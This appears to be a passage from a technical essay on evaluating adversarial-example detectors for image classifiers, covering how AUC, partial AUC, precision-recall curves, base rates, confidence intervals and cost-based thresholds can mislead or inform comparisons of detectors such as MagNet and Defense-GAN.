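where each w is a group's share of the attacked images. Samangouei's five AUCs on Fashion-MNIST run from 0.775 at ε = 0.1 to 0.985 at ε = 0.3. Pooling the five groups in equal numbers would give 0.91, and no reader could guess from that figure how poorly the detector does at ε = 0.1.

Granese and colleagues report MagNet's results separately for each perturbation size. The table gives the results for PGD attacks on MNIST with a cap on the perturbation's L2 length.

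| Cap on L2 length | AUC | FPR needed to catch 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.643 | 82.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.744 | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.908 | 32.2% |
| 1 | 0.991 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| Average over all L2 attacks | 0.900 | 28.7% |

The respectable average gives equal weight to settings where detection is nearly perfect and settings where it nearly fails. A curve drawn from the pooled images would probably look even better, because small perturbations fool the classifier less often and Granese and colleagues drop the failed attempts. Most of the remaining adversarial images would have large perturbations, which MagNet detects easily.

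The overall AUC also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. On CIFAR-10, MagNet has an overall AUC of 0.646, but its AUC is 0.496 for attacks that limit the sum of the pixel changes and 0.799 for small rotations and shifts. The hardest attack also differs between detectors. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a GAN-based detector, reports its highest AUC, 0.961, for FGSM and only 0.883 for geometric attacks. For the detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), FGSM was the hardest of four attacks, with an AUC of 0.880 compared with 0.982 for PGD. Adding more FGSM images to a pooled test would therefore tend to raise the first detector's AUC and lower the second's.

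A better summary is the "detection floor", the smallest attack size at which the AUC reaches 0.9. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) reports this floor for a detector of tampered signals in a surgical robot, testing many attack sizes and interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale. The same method gives a floor of about ε = 0.16 on Fashion-MNIST and below 0.1 on MNIST for the Defense-GAN figures. A lower floor is better, and adding easy attacks at large sizes cannot improve it.

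The combined test used by Granese and colleagues counts an image as missed if the detector misses any version of it, instead of averaging over the versions. The result therefore depends on the number of versions, as *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) points out. For example, a detector that caught each of four versions 90% of the time, independently, would catch all four only about 66% of the time.

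The effect on real detectors ranges from slight to severe. MagNet's AUC on MNIST was at most 0.5 percentage points below its worst result for a single version. For a detector that uses the geometry of the classifier's internal representations, the same gap was up to 28.9 points on CIFAR-10. MagNet's AUC probably drops so little because reconstruction error depends mainly on the size of the perturbation, which is similar in all the versions.

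### Settings chosen with the answers in hand

Samangouei and colleagues varied L and R on the same FGSM images they used to report their results. This fairly shows what the two settings do, but the best AUC in such a sweep is an optimistic estimate of how well the detector will perform, because a defender has to fix L and R before the attack arrives. Samangouei and colleagues concede that the settings may be hard to tune without knowledge of the attack.

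The threshold does not affect the AUC, but it affects any accuracy or detection rate quoted beside it. Picking the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the test images makes even a useless detector look better than chance. If clean and attacked scores come from the same distribution, a threshold picked this way classifies an average of 65% of the images correctly in a test with five of each kind, 54% with 100 of each, and 51% with 1,000 of each. Setting the threshold on separate clean images avoids the problem, and *Learning to Verify* does a version of this by calibrating its detector to flag 5% of clean inputs.

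Detectors that learn from attacked images depend much more on which attacks the researchers choose. *NCCR* (2025) trained detectors on one attack and tested them on others. On MNIST, training on FGSM gave an AUC of 0.994 for FGSM but 0.922 for JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Training on JSMA instead raised the AUC for JSMA to 0.954 and lowered the AUC for FGSM to 0.923.

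The choice of test images can change which detector wins a comparison. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives separate results for attacks seen in advance and unseen attacks. On ImageNet, its own detector, which needs no attacked images for fitting, had the highest AUC (0.976) when FGSM was unseen but fell behind the strongest competitors when FGSM was seen.

The largest contrast is between two tests of detectors that use natural scene statistics, which are regularities in the brightness of neighbouring pixels that a perturbation disturbs. Kherchouche and colleagues trained one such detector on PGD images and tested it on successful FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Its AUC was about 0.997 or higher on all three image collections, including CIFAR-10. Granese and colleagues trained a detector of this type on PGD images with ε of about 0.03, and its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.718 in their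 combined test. That test included more attacks, many perturbation sizes and a stricter rule for counting a detection, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

Reconstruction detectors avoid most of this because they train only on clean images. For them, it is enough to choose L, R and the learning rate using one set of attacks and report results on others.

### Clean images and their attacked copies

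Samangouei and colleagues scored each test image and its attacked copy, so the two lists of scores are not independent. A digit that is hard to reconstruct will usually have a high error both before and after the attack.

The AUC ignores these pairs. In the example with five digits, every attack raises the error of its own digit, so a comparison within pairs would always be right, but the AUC is only 0.84. A paper can usefully report both measures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* made the comparison within pairs for a detector that estimates how typical an image is of its class. On CIFAR-10, the score moved in the wrong direction for 80% of the attacked images, which looked more typical than their own originals.

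Pairing clean and attacked versions of the same digit affects the AUC's margin of error. A standard way to estimate this margin is to draw a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, recompute the AUC, and repeat the process a few thousand times. With paired data, the random draw should pick digits rather than individual scores, and include both scores for each digit. If a digit has several attacked copies, all of them should be included, because ten attacks on each of 1,000 digits are not 10,000 independent tests.

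A formula also gives nearly the same answer in large samples. For each digit, it adds the share of clean errors below that digit's attacked error to the share of attacked errors above its clean error. In the example, the sums are 1.6, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.4, and their average is twice the AUC. The standard error of the AUC is the standard deviation of these sums divided by the square root of the number of digits, which is 0.08 here. Treating the clean and attacked images as unrelated would give 0.14.

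Five digits are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but ignoring the pairs does typically overstate the uncertainty. This is because an unusual digit makes detection look easier through its attacked copy and harder through its clean one, and the two effects partly cancel. Ignoring the pairs can also hide a real difference between two settings of L tested on the same digits. To compare the settings, it is better to resample the digits and compute the difference between the two AUCs each time.

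### Scores that change from run to run

An autoencoder without added randomness gives an image the same score every time. Defense-GAN starts its search from random codes, so its score for the same image can change between runs.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each start has a 30% chance of leading to a good reconstruction, and that the detector flags an image when all of its starts fail. With ten starts, the detector wrongly flags 2.8% of clean images on any given run, and about 5.5% get a different verdict on a second run. With twenty starts, about 0.16% get a different verdict. Real failures cluster in images that are hard to reconstruct, so verdicts would change more often for a smaller group of images.

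Besides making the curve less precise, this variation can help an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If the detector draws new starting points each time and has a 90% chance of catching the image on each attempt, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. Using the same starting points for every submission of an image would prevent this, but an attacker who learned them could tailor an image to them.

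A single ROC curve reflects the random starting points used in the search, but it does not show how much the curve would change on another run. Measuring that change requires repeating the whole search on the same images with new starting points. Retraining the generator also introduces variation, and measuring that variation requires separate repeats. *GraphRectify* runs every combination of dataset, attack and method with three random seeds and keeps both the result for each seed and the average.

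### What another team needs to redraw the curve

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per score. Each row would list the original image, the run, the attack and its ε, the actual L2 length of the perturbation, the classifier's label and the reconstruction error. Clean, noisy and corrupted images would have rows too. Readers could then include or exclude failed attacks, separate weak attacks from strong ones, and resample the images in pairs.

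The file would not show how the researchers chose their settings, so the paper has to state L, R, the learning rate and the rule for the threshold, and which images and attacks they used to choose them. It also has to explain how they made the attacks, since PGD with ten steps can produce quite different images from PGD with a thousand steps and several restarts.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* recommends testing detectors with strong iterative attacks rather than FGSM or JSMA alone, and showing that an attacker who knows about the detector also fails. It also recommends testing on more than MNIST, because detectors tested only on MNIST typically did badly on CIFAR-10, and releasing code. Seven of the ten detectors it examined had no public code, even after requests to the authors, and had to be rebuilt from their descriptions.

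*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds a check on the attack. The tester alters the classifier so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist near a given image, then runs the attack. If the attack cannot find that example, its failure against the real defence is weak evidence that the defence works. For a detector, the attack must pass two such tests, finding an adversarial example that the detector accepts in one and an adversarial example that the detector flags in the other. An attack that passes only one test targets the classifier and not the detector.

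## Reading the curve when attacks are rare and false alarms costly

A detector runs at one threshold, so a defender must pick one point on the ROC curve. If nearly all incoming images are clean, that point needs a very low FPR. The curve is hard to read there because FPRs from 0 to 1% take up only a hundredth of the plot's width.

### Curves that cross

In the earlier example using the normal model, two detectors had the same AUC but very different TPRs at 1% FPR. Detector A's reconstruction errors are twice as spread out on attacked images as on clean ones, and the reverse is true for detector B.

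| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| TPR at 30% FPR | 90% | 98% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 66% | 7% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 51% | 0.1% |
| Average TPR at FPRs below 20% | 80% | 63% |
| Average TPR at FPRs below 1% | 59% | 3% |

A catches more attacks than B at FPRs below about 15%, where the two curves cross, and fewer above that. These differences cancel in the AUC. At an FPR of 0.1%, B does no better than flagging images at random.

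The last two rows of the table are partial AUCs, which count only the area at FPRs below a chosen cutoff. Each is divided by the width of the range it covers. B looks moderately worse than A with a cutoff of 20%, which Wang and colleagues used, but useless with a cutoff of 1%.

A logarithmic FPR axis makes the difference visible on the plot. If the axis runs from 0.01% to 100%, FPRs below 1% take up half of its width. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes a milder alternative, the concentrated ROC plot, which stretches the left side of the axis with an exponential function. At one setting, FPRs from 0 to 50% take up 97% of the width, but those below 1% take up only about 7%. The paper also mentions a score called ROC50, which counts the true positives found before the fiftieth false positive.

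The simplest remedy is to report the TPR at a fixed FPR, such as the 1% that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* recommends. That paper's results show why the TPR must be reported with the FPR. Two detectors trained on attacked images caught about 98% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they caught 70% only by also flagging 40% of clean images.

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compares detectors of attacked texts at an FPR of 10% rather than 1%. It also describes the TPR as the share of flagged texts that are adversarial. That share is actually the precision, which can differ greatly from the TPR when attacks are rare.

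### How many alarms are real

Let π be the share of incoming images that are attacks. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack. A million images then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean images. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% catches 95 of the attacks but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real.

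The next table gives the same calculation for other FPRs. The third column keeps the TPR fixed at 95%, which is generous because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. The last two columns therefore use the TPR at each FPR on the ROC curve of a detector with an AUC of 0.998, assuming the normal model with equal spreads.

| FPR | False alarms per million images | Real alarms if TPR stays at 95% | TPR at AUC 0.998 | Real alarms at AUC 0.998 |
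|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 95% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 82% | 7.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 61% | 38% |

Even this excellent detector has to miss 39% of attacks before a third of its alarms are real.

The argument comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), which concerns break-ins to computer networks. Its example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If the detector judges the records in groups of ten, it judges 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches 70%. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real even if it catches every intrusion. The share of alarms that are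 real therefore depends far more on the FPR than on the TPR.

Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how operators respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. He also found that several published intrusion detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high to meet his requirement.

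An alarm can be useful even when precision is low. In the image example, a flagged image at 1% FPR is 94 times as likely to be an attack as an average one, so the detector can select images for a slower second check. If that check also has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, and its errors are independent of the detector's, about 47% of the images flagged by both are attacks. Independence is doubtful, however, because both may flag an unusual but genuine photograph.

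All these figures depend on π, and Axelsson assumed his attack rate because real figures were hard to get. Detection experiments seldom provide a real rate, since the researchers make the attacks themselves. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, for example, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) imitate deployment by perturbing 500 correctly classified test examples at a time and mixing them with unaltered ones. Their results show how well a detector ranks the examples in such a mixture, but not how often attacks would occur in a working system. Yoo and colleagues mention only in passing that adversarial examples are sparse in the real world.

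The attack rate can also change over time, because attackers decide when to attack. If one image in 100 is an attack during a campaign, 49% of the alarms from the detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% are correct. A defender could notice such a campaign because the share of flagged images would almost double, from 1% to 1.9%. Attacks at a rate of one in 10,000 would raise the share only to 1.009%, and the defender would have to know the detector's FPR to within a hundredth of a percentage point to notice the change.

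### Measuring a low false positive rate

Few tests come close to that precision. Meng's MagNet paper limited the FPR of each MNIST detector to 0.1% on 5,000 validation images, so each detector could flag at most five. If a detector with a fixed threshold then flagged five of 5,000 new images, the 95% confidence interval for its true FPR would run from about 0.03% to 0.23%.

Meng used the same 5,000 images to choose the threshold, which changes the calculation slightly. If the threshold equals the sixth-largest clean error, the FPR interval runs from 0.04% to 0.23%. Either interval leaves the share of real alarms uncertain. With a TPR of 95% and one attack per 10,000 images, 24% of alarms are real at an FPR of 0.03%, but only 4% are real at 0.23%.

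The separate MNIST test set, with 1,000 images, was too small to check the rate. A detector with a true FPR of 0.1% would raise no false alarms in 37% of tests that size, and a detector that flags none of 1,000 clean images could plausibly have a true FPR as high as 0.3%. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 clean images, more than the whole of MNIST.

The TPR at a fixed FPR has two sources of error, because the tester must estimate the threshold from clean images and then the TPR from attacked ones. With n₀ clean and n₁ attacked images, drawn independently, the approximate variance is

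TPR × (1 − TPR) / n₁ + m² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / n₀

where m is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The slope matters because, where the curve is steep, a small error in the FPR causes a large error in the TPR.

The example detector has equal spreads, an AUC of 0.92, and a curve with a slope of about 14 at an FPR of 1%. The margins below are 1.96 times the standard error, for a 95% confidence interval.

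| Clean images | Attacked images | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% ± 9 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 37% ± 9 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 37% ± 4 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 37% ± 3 points |

Making more attacks barely helps if there are too few clean images. This is a problem for researchers because collecting new photographs is harder than attacking the same image many times.

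The AUC can be estimated much more precisely. With 1,000 images of each kind, the same detector's AUC would be 0.92 ± 0.01, because the AUC uses every pair of clean and attacked images instead of relying on the few clean images with the largest errors. A test can therefore give a precise AUC but only a rough estimate of the TPR that the defender needs. Near an AUC of 1, a symmetric margin can extend past 1, so it is better to resample the test images, keeping attacked copies with their originals, and use the middle 95% of the resulting AUCs as the interval. The same method works for the TPR at 1% FPR if the tester resets the threshold in each resample.

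None of these intervals accounts for a change in the clean images. If a new camera raises the average clean error by half a standard deviation, an FPR of 0.1% rises to about 0.5% under the normal model, well outside the interval for MagNet.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

The right FPR depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. If a missed attack costs c_M and a false alarm costs c_F, the expected cost per image is

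π × c_M × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × c_F × FPR

Lowering the threshold a little catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. It is worth doing as long as the ROC curve is steeper than

(1 − π) × c_F / (π × c_M)

If one image in 10,000 is an attack and missing an attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, this slope is about 10. The table below applies the rule to a detector with an AUC of 0.98 under the normal model with equal spreads.

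| Cost of a missed attack, in false alarms | Best FPR | TPR there | Total cost, compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007% | 21% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 49% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 77% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 6.7% | 93% | 13% |

An FPR of 1% is a reasonable convention for comparing papers, but the best FPR for a particular system may be many times higher or lower.

At a cost ratio of 1,000, more than 99% of alarms are still false at the best threshold. That is acceptable if a false alarm does so little harm, for instance because the system just asks the user for another photograph. If a person has to investigate, the formula understates the harm because it leaves out Axelsson's point about trust, and an operator who ignores the alarms stops no attacks.

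The rule also distinguishes detectors A and B, which have the same AUC. At a cost ratio of 1,000, A cuts the total cost by 56%. B's false alarms add more cost than its detections save at every threshold, so the defender would do better to switch it off.

A defender who is unsure of the costs or the attack rate can repeat the calculation over a range of values. Cost curves, which Saito and Rehmsmeier also review, show the results in one plot. The horizontal axis combines the attack rate with the two costs, and the vertical axis shows the normalized expected cost.

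### The dispute over precision-recall curves

When one class is rare, many researchers replace the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve. It plots precision, the fraction of alarms that are correct, against recall, another name for the TPR, as the threshold varies. Davis and Goadrich (2006) argue for using it on heavily unbalanced data in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. When negatives are plentiful, a large rise in the number of false alarms barely changes the FPR, so an ROC curve can look nearly perfect while most alarms are false. The precision-recall curve reveals this problem because precision falls as false alarms increase relative to true ones.

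They also prove that, on the same test images, one detector's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. The two plots can thus favour different detectors only when the curves cross. Their example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | Area under the ROC curve | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
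| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Curve I has the smaller ROC area, but more than half of its positives rank near the top, which raises its precision-recall area.

Precision-recall curves need more care to draw than ROC curves. A defender can reach any point on a straight line between two points of an ROC curve, but on a precision-recall plot such a line usually overstates performance. Using the same numbers of positives and negatives, Davis and Goadrich interpolate between a point with 5 true and 5 false positives and one with 10 true and 30 false positives. At 8 true positives the correct precision is 0.286, but a straight line gives 0.35. In an extreme case from a larger dataset, straight lines raise the area under the curve from 0.031 to 0.50.

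Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people misread ROC plots by taking a low FPR to mean that most alarms are right. They compare two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. A classifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 gives the same ROC point on both, but its precision is 0.6 on the first set and 0.33 on the second. They also note that the baseline precision-recall area, which random flagging would achieve, equals the share of positives. With one attack per 10,000 images, it would be 0.0001 rather than 0.5.

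Precision depends on the mix of attacked and clean images, which is a weakness when researchers choose that mix. On a test set that is half attacked, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 99%. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the same detector's precision is 0.9%. A precision-recall curve from the balanced test would therefore mislead a defender more than the ROC curve, whose TPR and FPR do not depend on the mix. The defender can calculate precision from those two rates and any plausible attack rate.

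McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the better measure for unbalanced data. They show that both areas average the FPR over thresholds set at the scores of the positives:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all images flagged)

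Here π is the share of positives in the test set. At a strict threshold the detector flags few images, so dividing by the share of images flagged gives its false alarms more weight. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring scores raises the AUC by the same amount, but raises the AUPRC more when the pair's scores are higher.

The ten images from the hand-drawn curve illustrate this. Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order: a clean image with an error of 9 ranks above an attacked one with 8, and a clean image with an error of 6 ranks above an attacked one with 5. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.84 to 0.88. Average precision, a common estimate of the AUPRC, rises from 0.853 to 0.903 if the pair at 8 and 9 is swapped, but only to 0.877 if the pair at 5 and 6 is swapped.

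McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on how harmful each kind of error is, not on class imbalance. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives are very harmful, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug molecules. They prefer the AUC for early cancer screening, which also looks for something rare, because missing a case is so harmful. They also recommend the AUC when nobody knows how harmful each error is.

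They also warn that choosing a model by AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In one simulation, where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, selecting for AUPRC worsened the ranking within the 1% group. On real datasets, the evidence was mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives and clearer where the rates differed more. An attack detector could have the same problem if attackers target some users' images more than others.

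Much of the disagreement comes from later authors overstating the claim. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better when classes are imbalanced, 167 of them without a citation. The rest most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who argue that the precision-recall curve is more informative but never say that its area is the better measure.

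The cost rule suggests that class imbalance matters more in detecting attacks than McDermott and colleagues allow. The best slope on the ROC curve depends on the attack rate and the costs together, so the defender can't choose a threshold from AUROC or AUPRC alone. If the costs stay fixed and attacks become rarer, the best threshold rises into the region of highest scores, which AUPRC emphasises. If the cost of a missed attack is high enough, the best threshold moves back down.

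### Hand's objection to the AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that the AUC has a much more serious deficiency than the known problem that it can mislead when curves cross. As Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) summarise it in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, the AUC weighs the two kinds of error differently for different classifiers. But how much worse it is to miss an attack than to raise a false alarm should depend on the situation, not on the detector being tested.

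The AUC is the average TPR over all FPRs, so half of its weight falls on thresholds with an FPR above 50%. Each threshold is best only for a particular ratio of error costs. Under the normal model with equal spreads, and on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector with an AUC of 0.76 should use these high-FPR thresholds if a missed attack costs at least 1.6 times as much as a false alarm. For a detector with an AUC of 0.98, a missed attack must cost at least 90 times as much. If defenders always chose the best threshold for their costs, comparing the two AUCs would mean judging the detectors under different assumptions about those costs.

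With Hand's alternative, the H measure, the researcher chooses one distribution of cost ratios and applies it to every classifier. The score is based on the lowest cost each classifier can reach, averaged over that distribution. This removes the inconsistency, but researchers who choose different distributions can rank the same detectors differently. The AUC doesn't require that choice, which Hand counts as an advantage.

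Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defend the AUC. Hand's objection depends on how defenders choose their thresholds, and a different assumption removes it. Suppose that a defender sets the threshold at the error of an image drawn at random from a set that is half clean and half attacked, without considering costs. The average FPR and the average share of missed attacks are then both equal to

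3/4 − AUC/2

This holds for every detector, so a higher AUC means a lower average cost whatever the two errors cost.

Under this defence, the AUC is consistent but still not useful for rare attacks. With an AUC of 0.92, the average FPR under this assumption is 29%, and no defender who expects one attack in 10,000 images would accept that many false alarms. The H measure can give most weight to realistic costs if the researcher chooses a distribution concentrated on them. A defender who can name even a rough range for the attack rate and the costs can compare the detectors' expected costs directly, as with A and B, without using either summary.
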